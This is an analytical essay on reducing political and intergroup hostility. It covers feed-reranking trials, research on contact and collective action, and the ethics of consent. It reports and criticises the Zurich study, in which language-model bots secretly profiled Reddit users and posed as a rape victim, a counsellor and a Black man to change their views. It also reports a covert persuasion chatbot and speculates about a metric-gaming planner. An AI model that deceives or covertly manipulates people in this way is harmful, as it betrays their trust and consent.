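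Researchers in Denmark and Germany had 500 Americans vote on 72 short posts, then showed 1,000 other people small feeds built from those votes, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*. Feeds of posts that both liberals and conservatives had approved of increased agreement between the two groups in some cases. Feeds personalised to what a reader's own side liked produced the most polarised and least accurate beliefs, yet readers found them more insightful. A platform that asked its users which feed they preferred might therefore choose the one that divided them most.

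### One week with fewer hostile posts

Researchers long needed a platform's permission to change its feed. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, avoided this with a browser extension that intercepted the feed before it reached the reader. Before the 2024 presidential election, they recruited 1,256 American users of X who had agreed to some change in their feeds. The trial consisted of three days of normal use followed by seven days of altered feeds.

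A language model scored each political post on eight features, including dislike of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it showed at least four of them. In one experiment, the extension moved hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the reader's own politics. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds kept their original order.

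In the preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, about one in ten of them hostile. The first treatment cut exposure to hostile posts by 91 per cent, or roughly 15 posts a day. The day after the trial, people shown fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group did, on a thermometer from 0 to 100 (interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those shown more of them rated it 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in American attitudes.

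The two opposite results make a fluke less likely, though each interval only just excludes zero. Participants were also unlikely to have been trying to please the researchers, because 74 per cent noticed no change in their experience of X and the rest guessed wrongly what had changed. While people were reading the cleaner feed, their anger fell by 5 points out of 100 and their sadness by 4, but the survey the next day found no lasting effect on emotions.

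The accounts differ on whether cleaner feeds reduce engagement. The preprint found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, but The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that, in the published version, people with cleaner feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts.

### Six months and five rankings

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge used the same technique on a larger scale. From September 2024 to February 2025, its extension changed the feeds of American desktop users on Facebook, Reddit and X. Of 9,386 people, 2,729 kept the normal ranking and the rest each got one of five alternatives. The table gives each ranking's effect in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks effects significant at the 5 per cent level.

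| What the ranking did | Affective polarisation | Reported experience |
|---|---|---|
| Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Replaced political posts with ones that contradict party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Replaced political posts with ones rated well for both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 |
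| Added news from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics | −0.044* | −0.068* |

Affective polarisation is the gap between how people feel about their own party and about the other. Stray and colleagues found that it fell by 0.027 standard deviations across all five rankings, equivalent to about 1.4 percentage points on a question that divides people evenly. The gap between the two feeling thermometers, which averaged 40 degrees, narrowed by 1.5 degrees, though this result taken alone is significant only at the 10 per cent level. People seemed to become slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, but neither change is significant by itself.

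The purest form of bridging, which required approval from both sides, had the smallest estimated effect. It may still be as effective as the others, because each estimate has a standard error of nearly 0.02σ and the differences between the five rankings were too small to detect reliably in this trial.

Stray and colleagues report that people spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.20 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They conclude that reducing polarisation need not conflict with a platform's business. These figures look less general than that conclusion implies, because they nearly match the results for only the first two rankings in the table. The approval-based ranking cut time on X by half a minute a day, from an average of about three minutes. Weighting the five results by group size gives changes of roughly −0.29 minutes for Facebook, −0.11 for Reddit and +0.13 for X. These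 changes are in the same directions as the reported ones, but the gain on X is less than half as large.

The rankings also made people's experience slightly worse. The researchers asked whether people had recently felt a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, been affected negatively, or seen something bad for the world. A combined index of the answers fell by 0.038σ, mainly because of two rankings, one that added news and one that added posts challenging stereotypes. Both showed people material from accounts they had not chosen to follow, sometimes in place of posts they might have valued. The ranking that demoted insults reduced polarisation by about as much as the one that added news, with no detectable loss in experience, so it looks like the best of the five.

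General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The researchers detected no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party, support for political violence, or beliefs about how much violence the other party would support. The trial therefore provides no evidence that a better feed would reduce political violence.

### Why switching an algorithm off did little

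Before these trials, the best evidence came from experiments that academics ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election. They showed some users posts in chronological order, removed reshared posts for others, and showed a third group less from like-minded sources. Each change altered what people saw, but none had a detectable effect on polarisation.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. In 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, they became more likely to think the criminal investigations into Donald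 Trump were unacceptable. Among people who had already been using the algorithm, switching it off did not shift these opinions.

The algorithm had shown people more posts by conservative activists, and some people began to follow those activists. They would keep seeing the activists' posts even if they later turned the algorithm off. A trial that only switches an algorithm off, as Meta's did, could therefore miss an effect that occurred years earlier. The people who had chosen the time-ordered feed may also have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure.

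This explains the lack of effect on opinions better than the lack of effect on hostility. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, affective polarisation did not change even when people switched the algorithm on. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests a simpler reason, that Meta tested the wrong changes. A chronological feed does not single out hostile posts, whereas Piccardi's extension did. Platforms also change. Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* quotes Allen and Tucker, who warn that findings about Twitter four years ago may not apply to X today.

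### Why the shorter trial found more

Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5-degree effect as similar to Piccardi's 2.1, but the two figures measure different things. Piccardi's is a change in warmth towards one party, which has a standard deviation of about 20 degrees, so the effect is roughly 0.10σ. Stray's is a change in the gap between two ratings, which has a standard deviation of 35 degrees, so the effect is only 0.04σ. In standard deviations, Piccardi's one-week trial found an effect more than twice as large as Stray's six-month trial.

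Much of the difference probably comes from how much of people's reading each trial controlled. Piccardi's team chose people whose feeds contained politics and asked them to use X daily in a web browser, which they did for an average of 44 minutes. In the longer trial, the extension recorded only about eight and a half minutes of use a day across all three platforms. Neither extension could change the feeds on people's phones, where most social media use takes place.

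Results also depend on when they are measured. A survey taken the day after a week of calmer reading can pick up a passing mood, and brief treatments for partisan animosity have lost most of their effect within a week. Over several months, the novelty wears off and people adjust their habits. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that this takes about three months, so their trial probably measured whatever effect remained afterwards.

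Chance may also explain part of the gap. An estimate in Piccardi's main comparison had to reach about 2 degrees to be significant, so if the true effect is smaller, the trial overstated it. A trial that randomised how long people keep an altered feed would separate these explanations, but nobody has run one.

The long trial's advantage is that its effect need not fade, because a platform can keep a ranking running. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding". "Permanent" goes too far, since the team did not report what happened after the extension was removed, and six months produced no sign of compounding. But a platform-wide change would reach phones, and people who become less hostile may share fewer hostile posts. Politicians and journalists might also write differently if outrage no longer brought them readers. These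 effects could make the true benefit larger than 0.03σ, and no trial on a few thousand scattered users can measure them. But writers could also learn to phrase attacks so that the classifier misclassifies them as compassionate.

### Reading about people and meeting them

Showing people more of the other side can backfire. Bail and colleagues paid American partisans to follow accounts with opposing views. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* reports that Republicans became more polarised, and that Democrats did too, but by an amount that chance could explain. According to the review *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, the posts came from the other party's opinion leaders. Such contact meets almost none of Allport's conditions, because a reader and a famous politician are not equals and have no task in common.

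Piccardi's trial involved hardly any contact with the other side. The posts that made people colder toward the other party matched their own politics, so the extra hostility they saw came from their own side. Demoting such posts may work by removing a source of hostility. That can be worth doing, but it doesn't help people form friendships across party lines.

Feeds, like contact programmes, can create lasting ties. The Iraqi footballers kept training together, and the users of X kept following the accounts that the algorithm had introduced them to. A ranking that led people to follow a few opponents they respected might therefore have effects that outlast it, though Bail's experiment suggests that the choice of opponents would matter a great deal.

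## Whether less hostility can mean less pressure for justice

Most of the software trials brought together Democrats and Republicans, who take turns in power. Many hostile groups are less evenly matched. Roma in Hungary and Syrian refugees in Lebanon live among people with more money and more political influence, and some of what a survey records as their hostility may be anger at how those people treat them. A designer could soothe the anger and leave the treatment as it was. Critics of contact programmes fear exactly this, and their argument has four steps:

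1. Friendly contact makes disadvantaged people like the advantaged group more.
2. As they come to like it, they see less injustice in their own position.
3. People who see less injustice take less collective action, meaning protests, petitions and anything else that aims to improve their group's position.
4. Advantaged groups rarely give up their advantages without pressure, so a programme that lowers hostility can help to preserve the inequality.

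The evidence for the first step is mixed. In *Meta-Analysis of the "Ironic" Effects of Intergroup Contact*, Reimer and Sengupta (2022) cite an average correlation between contact and prejudice of −0.18 in minority groups and −0.23 in majority groups. More contact seemed to improve the attitudes of the Muslim boys at the Indian youth camps, but in the bakery only the Hindus' attitudes improved.

### The irony of harmony

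Saguy, Tausch and colleagues (2009), in *The Irony of Harmony*, tested the link between contact and perceived injustice by giving some groups in a laboratory more power than others. The groups then met and talked about either what they had in common or how they differed. Members of the weaker groups who had talked about common ground expected fairer treatment than those who had talked about differences, but the stronger groups did not treat them as fairly as they had expected. In a second study, Arabs in Israel who reported more positive contact with Jews thought Jews were fairer, and those who thought so were less supportive of social change.

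The laboratory result matters most because it shows people making a mistake. The weaker groups learned that their partners were pleasant and wrongly inferred how those partners would use their power. A reduced sense of injustice would have been reasonable if the stronger groups had been fair and contact had taught the weaker groups this. John Dovidio, one of the researchers, had proposed with Gaertner that contact should emphasise a larger shared identity, and talking about common ground is an obvious way to do that.

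Dixon, Durrheim and Tredoux (2007) found a similar pattern with real policies in *Intergroup Contact and Attitudes Toward the Principle and Practice of Racial Equality*, a telephone survey of 1,917 Black and white South Africans. Black respondents who had more positive contact with white people gave less support to policies meant to repair racial injustice.

### How large the loss is

To see whether the pattern holds more widely, Hässler, Ullrich and colleagues (2020), in *A large-scale test of the link between intergroup contact and support...*, surveyed 12,997 people in 69 countries. They measured contact in up to eight ways, such as the number of friends in the other group, and support for change in five, such as willingness to attend a protest. They calculated the correlation between each measure of contact and each measure of support. A positive correlation means that people with more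 contact supported change more.

| Group | People | Average correlation | Range across measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic majorities | 3,216 | 0.20 | 0.01 to 0.46 |
| Heterosexual people who are not transgender | 4,898 | 0.23 | −0.11 to 0.43 |
| Ethnic minorities | 1,000 | −0.04 | −0.28 to 0.21 |
| Sexual and gender minorities | 3,883 | −0.09 | −0.37 to 0.15 |

Among disadvantaged groups, more contact was linked to slightly less support for change on average, as the critics predicted, but the results varied a lot by measure. Minority members with more contact were less willing to join protests or to talk to their own group about injustice, but more willing to work with the advantaged group for equality. Meeting more people from the advantaged group went with only a small drop in support for change, while friendships and a lack of bad experiences went with a larger one.

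Reimer and Sengupta pooled 98 studies of 213,085 members of disadvantaged groups. Contact with the advantaged group had an average correlation of −0.07 with perceived injustice, −0.07 with support for policies such as affirmative action, and −0.06 with collective action, though the interval for collective action (−0.13 to 0.02) includes zero. They also estimated that between a quarter and just over a third of studies would show the opposite, with more contact going along with more support for change. Presumably some people notice how much better off the other group is only when they get to know it.

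Perceived injustice and collective action correlated at 0.31. If contact reduced collective action only by reducing perceived injustice, the expected correlation between contact and collective action would be roughly −0.07 × 0.31 ≈ −0.02. Reimer and Sengupta found a correlation three times as large, so either contact also works by other routes or something else explains the rest.

Factors other than contact may explain nearly all of the −0.07 correlation. Of the 140 samples, 126 came from surveys that questioned people once. An activist may avoid making friends in the advantaged group, and a richer member of a minority may both meet more of the majority and suffer less discrimination. Estimates of how much contact reduces prejudice fell from 0.43σ in mostly survey-based research to 0.08σ in preregistered experiments. The −0.07 correlation is equivalent to about −0.14σ. If it shrank by the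 same proportion in experiments, the loss would be about 0.03σ, or just over one percentage point on a question that divides people evenly. This is a guess, because the two biases may differ in size.

Reimer and Sengupta found evidence for another explanation. People who have more friendly contact with the advantaged group also tend to have less hostile contact with it, and hostile contact makes people angry enough to act. Once they controlled for hostile contact, friendly contact had a correlation of −0.05 with perceived injustice, which could be due to chance, and roughly zero with the other two outcomes. Hostile contact was still linked to all three outcomes.

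This means friendship is not to blame for most of the loss of pressure for justice, but it should not reassure a designer much. A good programme replaces hostile meetings with friendly ones, so it removes the experiences that push people to act. That is progress if the majority has stopped insulting people everywhere, but if people are polite only inside the programme and landlords and employers outside it still discriminate, participants may wrongly conclude that discrimination has declined. Reimer and Sengupta accept that planned programmes could reduce awareness of injustice.

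### Contact that names the inequality

Defenders of contact note that in Hässler's data, advantaged people with more contact supported change considerably more, and that advantaged people are the larger group in most countries. Jensen's call-centre experiment gives some causal evidence for this effect, since Hindus who had worked with a Muslim partner were more likely to say a year later that Muslims faced discrimination.

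As with disadvantaged groups, the correlations for advantaged groups may not show cause and effect, since open-minded people may be more likely both to make friends across the divide and to favour equality. People who accept racial equality in principle also often oppose the policies that would bring it about, a finding that Dixon and colleagues took as their starting point. And as Hässler and colleagues point out, if disadvantaged groups stop protesting, advantaged groups have little to show solidarity with.

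A designer may be able to keep contact friendly without weakening the pressure for justice. Shum and colleagues (2025) describe experiments on supportive contact, in which the advantaged partner is friendly but openly condemns the inequality. Becker and colleagues found that this contact did not reduce people's intentions to take collective action, while Droogendyk and colleagues and Techakesari and colleagues found that it increased them. Reimer and Sengupta cite a survey in which contact was associated with more support for change when disadvantaged people felt that the other side listened to them and thought them competent.

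This evidence is limited. Reimer and Sengupta found only two experiments that included a group with no contact, and intentions are easier to change than behaviour. Naming the inequality may also put off the people who benefit from it. In Lebanon, results were worst when Lebanese and Syrian pupils took the empathy lessons together. Tango's designers dealt with a similar problem by asking the easy questions first. Starting with easy questions might also work when introducing facts about wages or policing, though the Tango trials did not test this.

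### Anderson, Shelby and the burden of mixing

Philosophers have debated the same problem on a larger scale, asking whether racial justice in the United States requires Black and white Americans to live, study and work together. Elizabeth Anderson argues in *The Imperative of Integration* (2010) that it does. According to the Jesuit Social Research Institute's summary, Anderson holds that segregation keeps Black Americans from economic opportunities, causes stigma and discrimination, and prevents the communication that would make those in power answerable to them. In a lecture reported in University Times' *CRSP lecturer*, Anderson rejected remedies that omit integration, such as equal investment in segregated schools or stricter enforcement of anti-discrimination law.

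Anderson therefore sees contact as a source of pressure for justice. Officials who never deal with the people they harm can ignore them, and white people who never meet Black people as equals have little occasion to examine their own prejudices. But this argument requires much more than friendliness. Krishnamurthy explains in *Anderson on Democratic Ideals and Racial Integration* that Anderson wants citizens of all backgrounds to interact as equals throughout civil society. A football league that leaves jobs and schools as they were would fall far short of that.

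In *Dark Ghettos* (2016), Tommie Shelby denies that justice requires disadvantaged Black people to move into white neighbourhoods. Shelby blames the poverty of segregated Black neighbourhoods on unjust institutions, such as the economy, the schools and the criminal law. According to Poama's *Staying in or moving out?* (2017), Shelby's main objection is that those who have gained most from injustice should bear most of the burden of correcting it. Integration does the reverse, because the Black family that moves faces discrimination, harassment and perhaps violence, while its well-off white neighbours give up almost nothing. Shelby would enforce the laws against housing discrimination but also transfer money to poor Black neighbourhoods, so that people who prefer to stay can live decently.

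In *The Burdens of Integration* (2013), the philosopher V. Denise James writes that a Black person in a mostly white institution risks isolation, disrespect and becoming a token, and that white colleagues may use their friendship with one Black person as proof that they are not prejudiced. James also worries that Anderson's ideal of a shared democratic identity could be used to silence calls for justice. Saguy and colleagues found a related problem when talk of common ground led weaker groups to wrongly expect fairness. Matthew, in *Racial Integration and Devaluation*, goes further, arguing that Black Americans should reject integration because it would lead them to absorb more of white people's low opinion of them.

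Contact programmes burden the smaller group more, even when nobody intends it. Suppose a programme in a town of 80 Hindus and 20 Muslims gives every Hindu one meeting with a Muslim. Each Muslim then has to attend four. If one person in ten on each side is insulting, a Hindu has a 10 per cent chance of an insulting meeting, and a Muslim has a 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34 per cent chance of at least one. The Muslims at the bakery also had to win over sceptical partners, which is a further burden.

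Anderson's defenders reply that the alternative may not be available. Poama argues that integration has the better record and that governments with limited money should spend most of it on integration. The Gautreaux programme in Chicago helped poor families move to the suburbs. Later, 75 per cent of the children who had moved had jobs, compared with 41 per cent of young people in the ghetto.

Madva is more cautious in *Integration, Community, and the Medical Model of Social Injustice*. Families chose to take part in Gautreaux, and it had no control group. A later programme, Moving to Opportunity, assigned housing vouchers at random and found no overall gains in education or employment, although a 2016 analysis found that children who moved when young later earned more. The evidence for integrated schools is much stronger, and poor and minority pupils gain most from them. Madva considers the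 evidence for integration mixed overall, but criticises Shelby for providing almost no evidence for the alternative. He recommends many small trials of both approaches before anyone expands either.

Better evidence that integration works would not answer Shelby's objection, because a remedy can work and still put the burden on the wrong people. A designer can reduce the unfairness, for example by paying people for each meeting, so that a Muslim who attends four meetings earns four times as much as a Hindu who attends one. Making people mix to get something they are already owed is harder to justify. The Nigerian programme channelled money for boreholes through joint committees of farmers and herders, and Shelby would ask whether either community should have had to cooperate with the other to get clean water.

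### What a second measure would add

Anderson and Shelby disagree about mixing, but neither would accept friendliness as the test of success. A designer who scores only friendliness therefore disagrees with both of them, perhaps without noticing, and this could affect a planner's choice.

A town council rents homes to 800 majority tenants and 200 minority tenants. It takes four weeks to repair a majority tenant's boiler and twelve weeks to repair a minority tenant's. The council randomly assigns tenants to no programme or to one of two series of shared meals. At the first series, people talk about their children and hobbies. At the second, they also look at the repair records together. The table shows what the results would be if each programme covered the whole town.

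| | No programme | Meals only | Meals and repair records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other group (0–100) | 40 | 50 | 46 |
| Minority tenants who would sign a petition for equal repairs | 60% | 50% | 65% |
| Majority tenants who would sign it | 20% | 25% | 40% |
| Total signatures | 280 | 300 | 450 |

A planner that maximises warmth will choose the meals without the records. It will count a minority tenant who no longer minds waiting twelve weeks as a success, although the boiler is still broken. Measuring willingness to sign as well shows that the meals alone make the minority less willing, but only if the council reports the results separately for each group. Total signatures still rise, because the majority is four times as large and its small gain outweighs the minority's loss.

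However, the number of signatures would be a bad target for the planner. Hostile contact is associated with more collective action, so a planner rewarded for signatures might learn to arrange insulting meetings. Signatures would also fall if the council started repairing every boiler in four weeks, which is what the petitioners wanted. The council therefore needs to track repair times too, and treat a fall in the minority's willingness to sign as a warning unless the gap in waiting times has narrowed. Whoever has the authority to set the programme's aims should decide how much warmth between the groups to give up to maintain pressure for justice.

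The warning will work only if the loss is large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 50 per cent, a trial needs about 380 minority tenants in each condition, which is more than this town has. Detecting a loss of 0.03σ would take about 17,000 in each.

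## What consent to a designed environment would require

The council in that example could run the dinners, track every score and repair the boilers without telling its tenants that the dinners were meant to change how they felt about each other. Many people would resent this even if the dinners did them good. Designers usually answer that people agreed to take part, so it matters what an agreement must include to count as consent.

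Research ethics sets four conditions for valid consent. People must be told what the designer will do, why, and what might go wrong, and they must understand it. They must also be free to refuse without penalty and able to withdraw later. The table applies these conditions to a programme that mixes two groups or changes what they see of each other.

| | Information | Understanding | Freedom to refuse | Ability to withdraw |
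|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace | A manager can explain the new teams in a short meeting | Good, since workers can see who is on their team | Poor, because the same manager decides on promotions | A transfer, if the firm has one to offer, or resignation |
| School | A letter to parents | Parents must judge on behalf of younger pupils | A family can object, but the child still needs a desk | A change of class or school |
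| Platform | Terms of service, which few people read | Poor, because a ranking combines many predictions | People can refuse only by not using the service | Closing the account and losing the contacts |
| Neighbourhood | Leaflets and meetings, which miss some residents | Good for a street party, poor for a program that matches people | Residents can skip the events but not the neighbours who attend | Moving house |

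Giving people the freedom to refuse contact with the other group may also make a programme less effective. The mixed teams at the bakery changed attitudes mainly where the men had to rely on each other.

### Why one person's agreement is not enough

A doctor can treat only the patients who agree, but a seating plan covers the whole class. If each of 30 families independently has a 95 per cent chance of agreeing to a mixed plan, the chance that they all agree is 0.95³⁰ ≈ 21 per cent, so about four classes in five would have at least one refusal. When one family refuses, the school can drop the plan, which lets that family decide for the other 29, or go ahead and override the refusal. Seating the child apart only partly solves this, because the child still spends the day in a room that the school has arranged for a purpose.

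The effects can also spread beyond the programme. Close friends of the call-centre workers in Jensen's experiment changed their views of Muslims, and most of the Nigerian villagers whose attitudes improved had never joined a committee. Requiring signed consent from all these people would be odd, since friends change each other's minds all the time. The designer has a stronger duty to people whom the design assigns to a seat, team or feed.

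Designers often cannot control what people lose by leaving. A baker who dislikes his mixed team can resign, but he loses his wage. A woman who quits a platform because of its ranking loses touch with the friends who stay, and they may be staying to avoid the same loss. A million people could stay on a platform that they would all rather leave together, so their staying is weak evidence of consent.

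A system that keeps learning may also stop doing what people agreed to. Residents might accept a program in January that introduces them to people from the other group, but by June, after more training, it might mostly be advising them which contacts to drop. Even after training ends, a planner's behaviour can change as conditions change. DeepMind's network planner, for example, became much more likely to cut off defectors as the game went on, so someone who judged it by the opening rounds would have agreed to something quite different.

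### Facebook's altered feeds

For a week in January 2012, Facebook ran an experiment on the news feeds of 689,003 users. It showed some of them fewer posts with positive words and others fewer posts with negative words. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), concluded that people had caught emotions from their friends' posts "without their awareness". Users who saw fewer negative posts, for example, used slightly more positive words and slightly fewer negative ones in their own.

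The researchers argued that the work complied with Facebook's Data Use Policy, which every user accepts on joining. *Emotional Contagion*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, describes two main objections. Users had given no consent beyond the standard terms of service, and nobody outside the project had given it a meaningful ethical review. The terms fail most of the conditions above because they did not tell users about this experiment, and users could not refuse or withdraw from an experiment they did not know existed.

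PNAS's *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* acknowledged questions about whether users had given informed consent and had a chance to opt out. It explained that Cornell University's ethics board had considered the project outside its remit because Facebook ran the experiment for its own purposes. The journal did not retract the paper. Discover's *Facebook Experiments on Users Faces Blowback* reports that news of the experiment angered scores of users.

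### The Zurich accounts on Reddit

The second case began as research on reducing hostility. A University of Zurich spokeswoman told The Washington Post (2025) that a university ethics committee had reviewed a project on whether AI could "reduce polarization in value-based political discourse". One of the project's four studies put chatbots into online forums.

The researchers chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there for others to argue against, and award a mark called a delta to any comment that changes their view. The team's draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how accounts run by language models replied to 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. For some replies, a second model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.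 The software wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, another model selected one, and a researcher checked it for harmful content. The forum bans AI-generated comments, and the team did not tell the posters or the moderators.

On the 478 posts that stayed up, the personalised replies earned a delta 18 per cent of the time and the replies without personal details 17 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for human comments. Profiling the posters was the most intrusive part of the design, and the gain of about one percentage point could easily be due to chance.

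Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports the moderators' finding that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that its importance to society justified breaking the forum's rules. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether users would still trust that they were arguing with other people, and whether the forum could work without that trust. The moderators said they gladly help researchers who ask first.

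The university at first defended the study, saying it had yielded important insights at minimal risk, though it formally warned the lead researcher. Its ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, but the committee's decisions were not legally binding. Retraction Watch later learned that the researchers did not follow the recommendations. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish. Swissinfo reports that a data protection official was concerned about the profiling, and that the committee plans stricter reviews and will coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

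The invented Black man matters most for anyone designing contact between groups. Researchers have tested chatbots that play a member of the other side, but on people who had agreed to take part in a study. Reddit users drew conclusions about a real group from a member who did not exist, and they had no reason to discount what he told them.

### When researchers may go without consent

Ethics committees sometimes allow research without consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst lists what a committee should check: that the risk is no greater than that of daily life, that no other method can answer the question, and that the knowledge is valuable enough to justify waiving consent. As soon as possible afterwards, the researchers must explain to participants what they did and why, and let them withdraw their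 data.

Hurst thinks that the Zurich study probably stopped being low-risk when its software played a trauma counsellor, but admits that a committee might not have foreseen that role. This is a general problem with generative software, because a committee approves a plan and the program then produces the details. The final check also protects people less in a designed environment than in a survey, because deleting someone's answers will not undo a friendship, a quarrel or a changed opinion.

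Hurst adds that researchers who work in a community also need the agreement of its authority. The rule was meant for rural communities, but Hurst applies it to schools, where researchers ask the administration first, and would have applied it to Reddit's moderators. Group consent of this kind can protect things that no single member owns, such as the forum's reputation for real argument. It is weaker when the community contains two hostile groups, because a village head may come from one of them or may owe his position to the quarrel. It is safer to ask a body that each group accepts as its own, so that the larger group does not consent on behalf of the smaller. Even then, the designer cannot know from a leader's approval whether the people who will do most of the mixing agree.

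These rules mostly don't apply when companies test their own products. In the United States, the main regulation, the Common Rule, covers research that the federal government funds or conducts, and it defines research as work designed to add to general knowledge. A platform's test of a new ranking to keep people scrolling usually meets neither condition. PNAS noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the rule. X can change every user's feed overnight, for as long as it likes, without getting the agreement that Piccardi's team needed to alter people's feeds for a week.

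After the Facebook affair, Meyer, Lantos and other bioethicists warned in *Nature* in 2014 that misjudging such studies would drive social trials underground. Facebook attracted criticism because it published its results, and a company that keeps its results private attracts none. This is a good reason not to make review depend on publication, but it hardly shows that the users had consented. A rule could instead apply to the intervention, requiring the same scrutiny whenever someone changes people's surroundings in order to change their feelings, whether or not anyone writes a paper about it.

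Academic review has gaps too. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 study of papers that used Reddit data, only 13.9 per cent of which mentioned an ethics board or anything similar. Reading public posts intrudes much less than answering them under a false name, but it can still upset people. One team had ethical approval but retracted its paper because of the distress caused to the community it had studied.

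### Whether disclosure spoils the effect

The Zurich researchers' defence depended on the claim that disclosure would have ruined the study. Designers could say the same of any environment meant to reduce hostility, arguing that people resist once they know the aim. The philosopher Luc Bovens similarly claimed in 2009 that nudges "work best in the dark". Nudges are changes to how a choice is presented that steer people without forbidding anything or paying them.

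The bots that Shirado and Christakis tested still worked when labelled, which is evidence that disclosure need not stop an intervention from working. However, the researchers labelled only the bots that offered people a chance to cut links to defectors. Players have an obvious reason to take that offer whoever makes it. An offer to meet someone from a group they dislike lacks that appeal, so a label might matter more.

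*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than hidden ones, by 0.12σ (interval 0.01 to 0.23σ). This advantage may not be real, because two corrections for selective publication reduce it to about zero, though a third raises it to 0.40σ. In the preregistered tests it was 0.04σ. Some of the notices also asked people to help the researchers, which probably inflated the effect. Still, there is little evidence in these results that disclosure makes nudges much less effective.

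The evidence is narrow, though. About 88 per cent of the results concern defaults, such as a pre-ticked box, and only two come from the field. Those two concerned food, and the difference between disclosed and hidden nudges was 0.02σ (−0.08 to 0.12σ).

Open persuasion can work better than hidden persuasion. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, without disclosing that it was doing so. Over eight weeks, this shifted attitudes by 0.034σ. A single openly persuasive conversation, held after eight weeks with an ordinary chatbot, shifted them by 0.36σ. This does not show that secrecy weakens an argument, because the hidden bot had to wait for the topic to come up and the effect of the open conversation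 had little time to fade. But a designer who hides the aim can't ask people to discuss it.

Telling people that they are dealing with a machine does not necessarily make them more guarded. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought a person had written them. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a program. A label can therefore meet the information condition for consent without making people better at resisting.

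In games where cooperating means giving something up, people often cooperate less with machines than with each other. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 people played with partners they knew to be human or AI. AI partners that always cooperated got less cooperation than human partners did, but AI partners told to balance their own interest with the common one got about as much. The main results were the same when participants were not told which partners were AI, so the AI's behavior seems to have mattered more than the label.

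None of these experiments involved groups that were hostile to each other. The nearest case is Sherif's 1953 camp, where the boys found a staff notebook and turned on the adults. But those boys found out they had been tricked, rather than hearing the plan on the first day, and if anything their reaction is an argument for telling people early.

There is also a better reason to withhold information in a short trial than in a permanent programme. People who know which version they have may adjust their survey answers to fit, so researchers can reasonably wait until the end to tell them. Once a town adopts the programme, there is no longer a comparison to protect, so Hurst's condition that no other method will do cannot justify not telling residents.

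### Refusing an offer, leaving, or agreeing in advance

When full consent isn't possible, a designer can settle for a weaker form. The network planner's players could turn down any recommendation, which is easy to provide and gives people a say in every round. But each person sees one offer at a time and never the overall pattern, so someone could accept fifty reasonable introductions without learning that the program was moving them away from their old friends.

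Refusing an offer also protects only the person who receives it. In Shirado and Christakis's games, one player in a pair could make or break the link without the other's consent. The bots increased the share of pairs that faced such a choice from 5 to 16 per cent a round, so players also had their links changed by others more often.

An exit option lets people reject the whole arrangement, but it is of little use unless they have somewhere comparable to go, such as a second class with an equally good teacher. If the most hostile families all choose that class, though, the school will have created the single-group setting that increased discrimination among the men in Nigeria. People do leave when it is easy. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues could analyse only 9,386 of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, because the rest either did not keep it for a week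 or did not complete a survey. Removing a browser extension takes almost no effort, and a town that made leaving as easy might lose a similar share of its residents.

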